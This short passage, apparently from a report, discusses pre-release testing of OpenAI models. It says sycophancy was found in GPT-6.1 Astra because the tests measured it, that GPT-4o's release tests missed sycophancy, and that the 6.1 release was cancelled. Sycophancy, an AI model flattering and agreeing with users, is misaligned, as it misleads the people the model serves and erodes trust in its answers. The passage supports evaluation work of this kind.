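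Neither Rai nor Mint gives the actual rates for GPT-6.1 Astra. The tests could find the problem only because they measured it, whereas GPT-4o's release tests didn't measure sycophancy and missed it. No one can check how well the tests predicted GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour in public use, because OpenAI cancelled its release. People have since used GPT-6.2 Astra, but that is a different model.
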